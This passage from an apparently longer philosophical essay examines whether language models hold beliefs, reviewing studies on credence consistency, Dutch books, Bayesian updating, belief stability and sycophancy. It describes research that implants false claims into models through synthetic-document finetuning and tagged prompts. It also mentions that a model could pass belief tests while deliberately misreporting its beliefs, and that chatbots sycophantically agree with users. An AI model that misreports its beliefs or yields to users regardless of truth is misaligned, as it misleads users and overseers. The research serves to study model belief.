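If a doctor says that a patient probably has kidney disease, but bets against it and sees no reason to test him, her colleagues will doubt that she believes what she said. Interpretationists, dispositionalists and representationalists all expect a belief to affect both what a person says and what she does. For degrees of belief, this means that a single credence, together with what the doctor wants, should explain her forecast, her bets and her medical decisions.

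Whether one belief explains several answers is, in one respect, easier to test on a language model than on a doctor. A doctor who has just stated a probability may choose her bets to match it, but researchers can ask a model each question in a new conversation, where the context window contains none of its other answers. Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder used this method in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* to test whether a single number could explain sixteen answers about the same case.

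### One number behind sixteen answers

They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a profile of a patient from a US health survey, such as a 70-year-old man with no diabetes or high blood pressure, and had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second was Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify the secret werewolves among them. The model read everything one player knew at a certain point in the game and had to judge whether another player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read about a social-science experiment and had to judge which of two groups would have the higher average result.

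Three of the sixteen questions asked how likely something was, and the model answered with a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". One question asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve spelled out when to act, in three different wordings. One told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least a third. Another said that missing a sick patient was twice as costly as screening a healthy one. The last offered a bet that would gain 2 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point if he didn't. Someone with a credence of *p* should take this bet if

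2 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

which means if *p* is more than 1/3. The costs lead to the same inequality, so someone who answers from a single credence should give the same answer to all three. Other versions used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder suppose that the model has a hidden credence *z* in each case, which its answers reflect imperfectly. One formula covers all three wordings:

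logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit *z* − logit τ]

Here τ is the threshold in the instructions, and the logit of a probability *x* is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). The number α measures how inclined the model is to act regardless of its credence, and β measures how closely its actions follow the gap between credence and threshold.

Suppose that the credence *z* is 0.6, the threshold τ is 1/3 and α is 0. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the credence and 0.5 for the threshold, which is three times smaller. The formula therefore makes the odds of acting 3 to the power of β. If β is 3, these odds are 27 to 1, and the model acts 96% of the time. If β is 0.5, they are about 1.73 to 1, and it acts 63% of the time. A perfectly rational agent would always act, because 0.6 is more than 1/3.

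### Why a higher credence must make action more likely

This test would be worthless if the hidden number could relate to the answers in any way. Someone could write a model's thirteen decisions about a patient in order as ones and zeros, put a decimal point in front, and call the result, say 0.1011001110100, the model's credence. This number would reproduce every decision, however erratic, but would have nothing to do with how likely the model takes the disease to be.

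Smolin and Wilder therefore require β to be positive, so that a higher *z* always makes action more likely, and they require stated probabilities to rise with *z* too. A model that screened patients when *z* was 0.2 or 0.8 but not when it was 0.5 would fit the formula badly. Smolin and Wilder tried loosening these requirements slightly, by adding a second hidden number or by letting the chance of acting rise along a more flexible curve. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions, which is good evidence that one number was enough.

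### How well the predictions worked

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on most of the cases. In the rest, they inferred *z* from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. For example, they predicted the thirteen decisions from the answers to the three probability questions, and then predicted those answers from the decisions.

They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. For yes-or-no decisions, concordance is the same as the AUROC used for truth probes, so guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower.

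With enough data on a model's bets, one could probably predict the next bet without referring to belief. Smolin and Wilder therefore also fitted the formula on two of the three wordings and tested it on the third, did the same with the three domains, and held out a wording and a domain together. Predictions remained very accurate for the most capable models but got significantly worse for weaker ones. For a strong model, a formula fitted to its choices about patients and experiments could thus predict its votes in Werewolf with the same α and β.

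Asking a model once for a probability was a good way to measure *z*. If the other fifteen answers predict a decision with a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone predicts it with a concordance of 0.86, the stated probability provides 0.36/0.40, or 90%, of the improvement over guessing, which has a concordance of 0.50. For the best models, the measured share was above 90%. Weaker models' stated probabilities predicted their other answers significantly less well.

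Weaker models also showed framing effects, deciding differently when the same choice was worded differently. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction about costs. Suppose a model's forecast is 60% but it refuses the two-to-one bet, which is worth taking at any probability above a third. One number still explains both its forecasts and its bets, despite the apparent contradiction, if the model reliably takes such bets when *z* is above 0.7 and refuses them below that. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models do have degrees of belief, but don't hold them as probabilities to which they then apply the stated rule. A reluctance to bet could also be ordinary caution about risk.

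The hidden credence can change while a model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking them for a number. After each piece of reasoning, they asked for a probability five times. About half of the variation in the 25 answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. In a further experiment, answers predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning, but answers that followed different reasoning still predicted one another to some extent. A credence therefore belongs partly to the model and partly to the particular instance.

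### When words and bets disagree

Other researchers have found much less agreement between what models say and what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models how likely various future events from the forecasting site Metaculus were. They then showed the models the market's probabilities and asked them to bet. If a model gives an event a probability of 70% and the market gives it 50%, the model should bet that it will happen. No model picked the side favoured by its own probability in more than 79% of its bets, and the GPT models picked the opposite side more often.

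The models were mostly able to bet sensibly. When the market put the probability of a fair coin landing heads at 25% or 75%, every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side. The bets were also not random, since each model mostly chose the same sides when the researchers changed the goal from maximising money to maximising its logarithm, which rewards caution.

The market's probability could be new evidence for a model, because other forecasters may know something that the model doesn't, but it would justify switching sides only if the model moved past the market's probability. A model that moves from 70% towards the market's 50%, say to 55%, should still bet that the event will happen.

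Pal and colleagues found a weaker version of the problem in other tasks. They gave models trivia questions and a search tool to use if they were unsure. Models generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the connection was only moderate, and in a few tests there was none. When a user says an answer is wrong, a model should also give way more readily if it is less sure of that answer, but most models did so only to a moderate degree. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty and they could have declined, even though their stated confidence was informative about whether they were right.

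Pal and colleagues offer two explanations, and think both are probably partly right. The questions may fail to measure the confidence that a model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. The first explanation fits Smolin and Wilder's results better, because their method finds the number that best explains all the answers, whereas Pal and colleagues compare each bet with a separate estimate of confidence. A model that bet "No" unless it was very confident would often fail Pal and colleagues' test, yet its bets would be easy to predict. The studies also tested different models. Pal and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and smaller models, while the strongest model in Smolin and Wilder's later study was GPT-5.6 Terra. But greater ability doesn't guarantee consistency, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

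Some contradictions come from mishandling the payoffs. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give the example of a student who has failed every course in his first year. Giving him academic support that he doesn't need costs 100, and failing to support him before he drops out costs 1,000. Support is therefore worthwhile if the probability that he will drop out is at least

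100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09

A model that estimates this probability at 0.3 and withholds support has applied the costs wrongly. If its estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.5 after it reads the costs, it has made a different mistake, because the costs are not evidence about the student.

Six small models made both mistakes. When they answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. Mentioning the stakes also shifted their probabilities by about 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation. Under Friedman and Duede's test, a probability that changes with the stakes behaves more like acceptance than belief.

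Three of the larger models contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of decisions when they reasoned step by step. Further training on worked examples reduced this to below 2% for the kinds of payoff in those examples. Many of the contradictions therefore look like failures of calculation. Someone who miscalculates a tip may still have a definite belief about the bill. But extra training can also make a model less coherent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that leading models rarely contradict themselves when researchers repeat a question, but models with additional training on a narrow task often do.

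### What a stated probability leaves out

A model may also act on information that its stated probability doesn't include. Suppose it gives many patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease in only some of them. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its diagnoses contain information about their health that its stated probabilities lack.

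Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turn this into a test. If the stated probability is the belief that the model acts on, then anyone who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the patient's health from the model's decision. A model that gave random probabilities and made random decisions would also meet this condition, so the test also requires the model's choices to shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Smolin and Wilder took their requirement about β from this second condition. Yamin, Tang and colleagues prove that a model meets both conditions exactly when some nearly rational agent could hold the stated belief and behave in the same way. The proof's only assumption about what the agent wants is that its preferences depend on its action and the patient's condition, and not directly on the description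 of the case. Without that restriction, we could explain any behaviour by saying that the agent wanted to behave that way.

They gave four diagnostic tasks to GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All four failed the first condition on every task, mostly by a small margin. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of about 15% for Llama and 5% or 6% for the others. Only one of the sixteen combinations of model and task clearly violated the second condition. When Smolin and Wilder applied the first condition to the hidden *z* of highly capable models, they found that the decisions added little information.

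The studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. A stated probability can be a good but incomplete summary of what guides a strong model's choices. It is not the belief itself, so a mismatch between a forecast and a bet does not necessarily prove that the model has no belief.

### Breaking the rules of probability

Someone's credences can guide her choices even if they are inconsistent. If she gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, she should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.10 and gets back $1 whether or not the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and anyone whose credences break the basic rules of probability is vulnerable to one.

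*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) looked for Dutch books in three models' answers to forecasting questions, such as whether a new Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule showed violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the figure fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

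Within a conversation, a model can check what it said earlier and subtract it from 1. The improvement suggests that the models can apply the rules, but that no common set of exact credences lies behind their answers in separate conversations. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding of one hidden credence behind answers to separate prompts, because a Dutch book needs only a small discrepancy. If a model gives 0.60 for an event in one conversation and 0.42 for its opposite in another, it is open to a sure loss, though the answers imply similar credences in the event, 0.60 and 0.58. Concordance measures whether cases are in the right order and is not sensitive to errors of this size.

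Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, studied how models change their probabilities when given new evidence. As Filbry and colleagues describe it, the method compares a model's new probabilities with those that Bayes' theorem gives from the model's own earlier estimates. A model that gave the umbrella man's figures for rain and grey clouds should raise its probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.56 when told that the sky is grey. An answer of 0.75 would be inconsistent with its earlier estimates.

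The models updated nearly perfectly when the evidence was presented in some ways, but seemed to use a learned rule of thumb when it was presented in others. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often led to better results on practical tasks than exact calculation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' estimates are wrong to begin with. If grey clouds come before 13% of dry days, rather than the model's estimate of 30%, then 0.75 is the right answer, and correct reasoning from the model's own figure would have given a worse one. An inconsistent model can therefore have a well-informed credence about rain and a bad estimate of how often dry days start out cloudy.

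Written reasoning also helps models update on evidence. Filbry and colleagues invented classes of protein and specified the exact probabilities of laboratory results, so each problem had a known answer. Models that answered immediately updated badly, but recent models that reasoned first came close to the exact answer, and most of their remaining errors were arithmetic slips.

People break the same rules. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models deviated from probability theory systematically, in ways that resembled human errors. When asked repeatedly about the same event, both models and people varied most if their average answer was near the middle of the scale. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models both came fairly close to what Bayes' theorem implied from their own earlier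 estimates, but deviated measurably. In the comic dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, when the audience objects to a speaker's mention of language models' "beliefs", the speaker replies that people's reported beliefs aren't stable either and don't necessarily explain their decisions.

The speaker is right that this kind of incoherence can't rule out belief, unless people don't have beliefs either. But similar errors don't show that people and models are equally coherent, or that their errors have the same cause. Smolin and Wilder didn't ask people their sixteen questions, so their study has no human score to compare with 0.8 or 0.95.

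### What good predictions leave open

An interpretationist who thinks that believing is nothing more than being interpretable can take Smolin and Wilder's results as strong evidence that the best models have beliefs about these cases. Others will want more, because a simple program could do even better on the medical questions. Suppose a hospital writes a program that adds up points for age, weight and blood pressure, converts the total into a probability of kidney disease, and compares this with any threshold the user enters. That probability would perfectly explain all the program's reports and decisions about a patient, but few people would say that the program believed the patient was ill.

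The hospital's program couldn't play Werewolf or handle a decision described as a bet in ordinary English. Because one formula covers such a range of cases, the strongest models are much more like believers than the program is. Even so, every test involved a single decision about a yes-or-no question. Schwitzgebel's belief* includes many other dispositions, such as mentioning the patient's kidneys when the patient asks about a new painkiller, and Smolin and Wilder agree that researchers still need to test other kinds of task.

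The formula also doesn't settle what the model's credence is. Suppose that where Smolin and Wilder infer a credence of 0.6, the real one is 0.43, so that the odds are 0.75 instead of 1.5. Suppose also that the model is keener to act than its instructions justify, with α equal to 3 × ln 2, or about 2.08. If β is 3 and the threshold is 1/3, then

logit Pr(act) = 2.08 + 3 × (ln 0.75 − ln 0.5) ≈ 3.3

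which again means that the model acts 96% of the time. The umbrella man's bets raised the same difficulty. Smolin and Wilder avoid it by assuming that a model's stated probabilities average out to its credence. This is reasonable for an honest model, but one that always exaggerated the risk could be just as predictable. Yamin, Tang and colleagues likewise accept that a sophisticated model could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs, and describe passing as closer to a failure to disprove the report than to proof of it.

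A representationalist would want to know what *z* corresponds to inside the network. Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from the model's answers and didn't look for it in the activations. Every prompt contained the patient's whole profile, so the model might have reached its forecast and its screening decision through separate computations that usually agree. Researchers could look for a state in the activations that rises and falls with *z*, change it, and see whether the forecast, the bet and the screening decision all move together. If only the forecast moved, the model's words and choices would have different causes, even though *z* had predicted both.

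## Whether a model's beliefs spread, persist and respond to evidence

Smolin and Wilder asked for one decision about one case, but most beliefs affect many decisions and last for years. Suppose a woman in Lille reads and believes that the French parliament has moved the capital to Lyon. She will expect the ministries and embassies to move there, look up trains to Lyon for an appointment with an official, and wonder what will happen to house prices in Paris. If she had only learned to answer "Lyon" in a quiz, she would do none of this.

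Her belief should also survive things that have no bearing on it, such as tiredness or a stranger's bad temper, but she should give it up when she learns that the article was an April Fool's joke. Meeting both demands is hard because a person who contradicts her is putting pressure on her and may also be giving her information. If she never changed her mind, she would withstand scoffing but also ignore the newspaper's correction. If she agreed with whoever spoke last, she would accept the correction and then drop it as soon as somebody disagreed.

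How a belief spreads is difficult to study using facts a model learned in ordinary training. A model may say that Paris is the capital of France and that the ministries are in Paris because its training text contained both claims. Researchers have therefore implanted false claims in models and looked at what else changes.

### Implanting a false claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. They measured "belief depth", meaning how far the model applies a claim to related matters, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it as it does ordinary knowledge.

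The claims had four levels of plausibility. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others concerned earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. "Subtle" falsehoods were technical, like the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. "Egregious" ones contradicted basic knowledge, like the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. Under that law, doubling the distance between two objects would cut the force between them to an eighth instead of a quarter.

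Slocum and colleagues tried three methods on each claim:

- **Prompting** puts the claim in the context window. Claude wrote 20 sets of instructions for each claim, and the researchers used the most convincing.
- **Direct editing** changes the weights that link a subject to a fact, so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F.
- **Synthetic document finetuning** trains the model further on 40,000 invented documents that take the claim for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The invented documents average about 500 tokens, so they contain roughly 20 million tokens in total.

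### Cakes at 450°F

One of the false claims was that 450°F is the standard temperature for baking a cake. To test how far it spread, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules about temperature in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget question doesn't mention cake temperatures, but the claim should still raise the estimate because hotter ovens wear out sooner.

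To test whether the claim survived scrutiny, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from "common sense and first principles". They also asked it to find the errors in a text that recommended 450°F, and had Claude argue against the claim in a four-turn conversation.

Finally, they trained truth probes on the model's activations for ordinary facts and checked whether the probes classified 450°F as true and 350°F as false. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on some of these claims to separate true from false, then tested the probes on a claim they had left out.

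| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | Training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the claim to related tasks | Usually, but less for egregious claims | Rarely | Usually, but less for egregious claims |
| Keeps to it under scrutiny and debate | Often gives it up | Rarely | Usually, but less for egregious claims |
| Ordinary truth probe classifies it as true | Usually, except for the most egregious claims | Less often | Usually, except for the most egregious claims |
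| Stricter probe fails to detect that it is false | No | No | For all claims about events after the training data ended and 3 of 5 about earlier events |

Prompting a model and training it on invented documents had similar effects until somebody challenged the model. When told that it had learned something false, the trained model kept to the claim only slightly less often, whereas the prompted model often went back to the truth. In debate with Claude, the trained model argued for the claim by citing details from the documents.

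Longer reasoning didn't help the model find the mistake either. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on six of the claims and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still answered 450°F. Models switched positions partway through their reasoning at most 10% of the time.

The claim about gravity was less secure. The trained model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when asked what was wrong with a text that stated the law, the model could identify the law as false. A dispositionalist could say that the model is in between believing the law and not believing it, as Geraldine is with her son's smoking.

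The variety of the documents mattered too. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about the claim as well as one trained on varied documents, but applied the claim much less to related matters. Direct questions therefore can't show whether a model has absorbed a claim or only learned to repeat it.

The stricter probe's successes are harder to interpret. A model might represent an implanted claim differently because of how the invented documents were written, rather than because it doubts the claim. The documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and one probe relied partly on features for how "normal" a text was. But it also relied on features for hypothetical situations, which would fit a model that was supposing the claim to be true without believing it.

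### Whether a deep belief is a real one

Tests of belief depth compare an implanted claim with what the model learned in ordinary training. If the model believes that Paris is the capital of France, and its state about an implanted claim, such as one about cakes, works the same way, it probably believes the implanted claim too. But if its state about Paris isn't a belief, the similarity shows only that the two states are of the same kind.

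Smith and colleagues point out that researchers can check whether an implanted belief took hold in much the same way as they check whether a model has any other belief. They also expect a belief's sensitivity to context to depend mostly on its content, not on whether researchers implanted it. We can therefore learn something about ordinary beliefs by studying implanted ones, but this can't settle what belief is.

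A narrower objection, which the experiments can test, is that the model is only playing someone who thinks cakes bake at 450°F. Slocum and colleagues told a model without this training to pretend that the false claims were true. It pretended well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, unlike the model trained on documents. This is good evidence against ordinary pretence, though the trained model could have learned a role so thoroughly that it stays in character even when asked to step out.

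In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play people from the past, such as Darwin, who would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They wrote one of the character's outdated claims into the model's side of the conversation, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also measured how far training moved such claims on a truth probe's scale, where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

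After training on 300 answers in character, the model gave the character's identity 98.4% of the time but defended the outdated claims only 14.2% of the time, and the truth scores of those claims rose by just 0.05. A more intensive method, which also trained the model to reflect on itself in character, raised the rate of defence to 62.3% and the truth scores by 0.12. A model that other training had made broadly malicious defended 56% of the false claims the researchers gave it, and the truth scores of its claims about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, rose by 0.28. Two models can therefore defend their claims about equally often even though one represents its claims as much closer to true. The comparison isn't exact because the claims were different, but it is a reason not to measure belief only by how often a model defends its claims.

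Developers can also train a model to pass the tests. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce a single model that would believe anything written inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in the tag, and then tested it on new claims. The original model usually went along with a claim in the tag but said that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, it acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt only 9% of the time. After training on 10,000 claims, the model did so 86% of the time, although it still gave way to push-back more than models trained on one claim each.

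Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag. This improved its results further, but they warn that it makes the tests harder to trust. A model can learn not to mention the tag without becoming any more convinced of the claim. They therefore decoded the model's activations into words and looked for terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These appeared no more often for false claims in the tag than for true ones. The model probably wasn't privately rejecting the claims, but it may have been only supposing them for the sake of argument, which doesn't require rejecting them either.

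### How well other beliefs support a belief

A model may give two claims the same probability even though one is more vulnerable to other claims the model finds plausible. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but hasn't ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. If the model supposes that Oslo is in Sweden, it should stop believing that Oslo is in Norway. Nothing it finds plausible would undermine its belief about Paris in this way.

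They turn this into a measure called graded belief stability, based on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's theory that a belief should stay probable given anything the believer doesn't reject. For a believed proposition P,

γ(P) = (number of other non-rejected propositions *x* for which Pr(P | *x*) > *t*) / (number of other non-rejected propositions)

Here Pr(P | *x*) is the probability of P supposing that *x* is true, and *t* is the model's threshold for belief. Suppose *t* is 0.6 and there are ten other propositions the model doesn't reject. If the probability that Paris is in France stays above 0.6 whichever of the ten the model supposes, γ is 10/10, or 1. If the probability that Oslo is in Norway falls to 0.05 when the model supposes that Oslo is in Sweden, but stays above 0.6 in the other nine cases, γ is 9/10, or 0.9.

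The researchers estimated these numbers by training probes to classify statements as true, false or neither. They counted a model as believing a statement if its probe classified the statement as true, and as rejecting it only if the probe classified it as false. The threshold was the lowest probability of "true" that the probe assigned to any believed statement. To estimate Pr(P | *x*), they applied a probe to sentences of the form "Given *x*, P".

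The researchers tested twelve models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Typical mean stability was 0.88 for statements about where cities are, 0.71 for statements about what drugs treat, and 0.74 for definitions of words. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The same beliefs also tended to be unusually stable or fragile for their probability across different models, though the correlations were modest.

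However, γ can fall for two different reasons, and it falls by the same amount in either case. One is that an irrelevant statement has affected the model or the probe. Many of the statements that a model neither believes nor rejects are about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and supposing that this is true should not lower the probability that Surat is in India. The other is that the model is reasoning correctly, as when supposing that Oslo is in Sweden lowers the probability that it is in Norway.

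Dies and colleagues also checked whether their probabilities were coherent. The probabilities for P, for *x* and for "Given *x*, P" should fit a single assignment of probabilities to the possible combinations of P and *x*. At most 0.21% of the pairs fit exactly, but most came close. The typical adjustment needed was 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for definitions. But even a small adjustment could change γ if it moved many probabilities across the threshold.

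To see whether stability predicts behaviour, they paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different γ. They asked the model whether each statement was true and then challenged its answer three times. If *u*₀ is the probability that the model first gives its answer, and *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are the probabilities of the same answer after each challenge, its movement is

(|*u*₁ − *u*₀| + |*u*₂ − *u*₁| + |*u*₃ − *u*₂|) / 3

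A model that goes from 0.9 to 0.8, back up to 0.85 and down to 0.7 has a movement of (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.1. Less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, typically between 0.01 and 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. This is fair evidence that γ captures something about how models behave, but γ wouldn't help much in predicting whether a particular model will give up a particular belief.

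In an earlier study, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) put 100 irrelevant statements into the context window and then asked 21 models about ordinary facts. Some of the statements came from familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Others were about invented places like Norminsk.

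After the statements about invented places, the models typically retracted about half of the facts about real cities they had previously accepted. They retracted 27% after statements from fiction, and only 17% if those statements were all true within their stories. The retracted facts were often obscure, technical or ambiguous. For example, "Lima is in Peru" is ambiguous because there is also a Lima in Ohio.

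A person who read a hundred sentences about Norminsk wouldn't start to doubt that Surat is in India, so this looks like a serious failure of persistence. But the models could also answer that a statement was neither true nor false, and they may have taken a list of nonsense as a sign that the whole exercise was about an imaginary world. If so, they may have misunderstood the question without changing any belief about Surat.

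The researchers found much smaller changes with probes, which retracted fewer than 8% of the facts in every subject. They retrained the probes with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true, and checked whether the probes still classified the facts correctly. The result shows that the boundary between true and false is hard to move by relabelling. The researchers didn't read the activations with the 100 statements in the context window, so the result doesn't show whether a model that has just read about Norminsk keeps its beliefs while its answers change.

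### Whether belief requires the ability to revise

So far, persistence has counted in favour of belief, but Helton (2020) argues in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* that too much of it rules belief out. In her view, people ought to revise their beliefs when they have strong enough evidence against them. If you believe there is fruit on the table and then see an empty bowl, you should stop believing it. Helton also holds that people can be rationally required to revise a state only if they can do so with the mental abilities they already have. Someone who can't read Mandarin isn't required to change her mind because of a text in Mandarin. Helton concludes that people can revise all their beliefs in response to strong evidence, so a state they can't revise in this way isn't a belief.

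The argument requires only that believers be able to respond to evidence, not that they usually do. Helton accepts that people often cling to their beliefs, and that affection can stop someone from seeing that a friend has stolen from her. Her view that the friend is innocent is still a belief if she would give it up once the affection faded, because affection is a passing state and she still has the ability to weigh the evidence.

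Helton's hardest case is Sheryl, who learns from good evidence that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain injury then leaves her unable to revise this one view. The market moves to Sundays, her friends tell her so, and she comes across it herself one Sunday, but she still turns up to shop every Friday. On Helton's view, Sheryl doesn't believe that the market is on Fridays.

Most people would probably say that Sheryl believes it, and so would a dispositionalist, since she says it, acts on it and reasons from it. Helton replies that none of these is enough. A man who suspects his husband of cheating may sincerely deny it, a person pretending to be an elephant acts on the pretence, and a geometry student reasons from an assumption she means to refute. Helton also thinks that all three can occur together without belief, as in a novel about a girl whose lasting fantasy that her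 uncle is a vampire helps her cope with his abuse. But Sheryl isn't using the market to cope with anything, and "supposition" is a strange word for something that leads her to go out every Friday. Helton's reply gives a reason to doubt that Sheryl believes it only to someone who already accepts both premises of Helton's argument.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider how the argument applies to language models. Nothing a user types can change a model's weights, so if its belief about Paris is stored there, the model seems to be in the same position as Sheryl.

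Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models can learn from what is in the context window. A model given Einstein's and Gandhi's nationalities will often do better when asked for Marie Curie's, because the examples show what sort of answer the user wants. In one experiment, GPT-2 improved with more examples much as it would if it updated by Bayes' theorem. A model that reads a convincing decree moving the French capital to Lyon can also give Lyon as the capital for the rest of the conversation. It will forget the decree afterwards, but they point out that people forget too.

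This reply may save only occurrent beliefs, those active in a particular conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that Helton's argument could leave a model without stored beliefs. Its weights would then contain fixed representations that guide its answers without being beliefs. But suppose a man with amnesia accepts every day that the market is no longer on Fridays, and wakes up every morning thinking that it is. We would naturally say that he believes this when he wakes, and unlike Sheryl, he can respond to a flyer. Helton counts weakening or suspending a state as revising it, and doesn't say how long the change has to last. A language agent that keeps notes between conversations could make its revisions last longer.

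Developers can change the weights by further training, but Helton requires that revision be something the believer does with her existing abilities. Retraining looks more like an operation to repair Sheryl's brain than like Sheryl reading a flyer. Slocum and colleagues got mixed results on whether a model in training at least responds to evidence as a reasonable reader would. Less plausible claims took more documents to implant, as they should. But whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none at all made little difference. A careful reader would trust a well-known cookery school more than an anonymous source, though the source might matter less to her if every document she found agreed.

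Helton's view also changes how to interpret a successful debate. When the model trained on the cake documents refuses to give up 450°F, it is counted as having a deep belief. But if no evidence could change its answer, Helton would say that it has no belief about cakes. The debates don't show whether evidence could change it, because Claude offered only arguments, while the model had been trained on 40,000 documents. A better test would increase the evidence step by step, from one recipe to a shelf of them, and then to photographs of burnt cakes with an oven thermometer beside them. A model with a belief should keep its answer at first and change it as the evidence accumulates.

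### Evidence and pressure

Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, or agreeing with users whether or not the users are right. Training on human rankings may encourage this, because people tend to like agreement. A chatbot that tells an annoyed user "You're right, it's Lyon" seems to lack a stable belief about the capital of France. But giving way is sometimes reasonable, since users often know things that a model doesn't.

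Suppose that users dispute 5% of a model's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If the model has a credence of 0.7 in its answer to an obscure question and the user says it is wrong, its credence should fall to

(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.19

If a model has low confidence in its answer, a user's objection should make it change that answer. If it starts with a credence of 0.9999 that Paris is the capital of France, the same objection should lower this only to about 0.999. If the user then repeats the objection more forcefully, neither credence should move much further, because the repetition adds little information.

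Many tests of persistence mix pressure with evidence. "Many experts disagree" is a reason to reconsider if it is true, and Sutradhar and Roger similarly had the user say that authoritative sources contradicted the model. A model that gives way in these tests may be yielding to pressure or responding sensibly to evidence. Dies and colleagues make a related point that a false belief that resisted all counter-evidence would be very stable by their measure, so they don't want developers simply to maximise stability.

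Researchers could test whether a model responds to evidence or to tone by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Du, Kümpel and colleagues, in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, classify the ways users express beliefs into 17 types by form, tone, how certain the user sounds and how she indicates the source of her information. If a model responds to evidence, the source should affect its answer more than the tone does. If a polite user and a furious one paste in the same official decree, the model's answer should shift by about the same amount for each. If two equally furious users disagree with the model and only one has the decree, its answer should shift much more for that user.

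A model that gives in to a user for no good reason may not have changed its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's answers might vary because it consistently aims to please the user and so says things it doesn't believe. After a model concedes that the capital of France is Lyon, researchers could test this by asking it to plan a visit to the French finance ministry. If it sends the user to Paris, it was probably only being polite when it conceded. If it books a hotel in Lyon, the concession has spread to its plans, though a very obliging model might book the hotel just to please the user.

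## Which thing would have the beliefs

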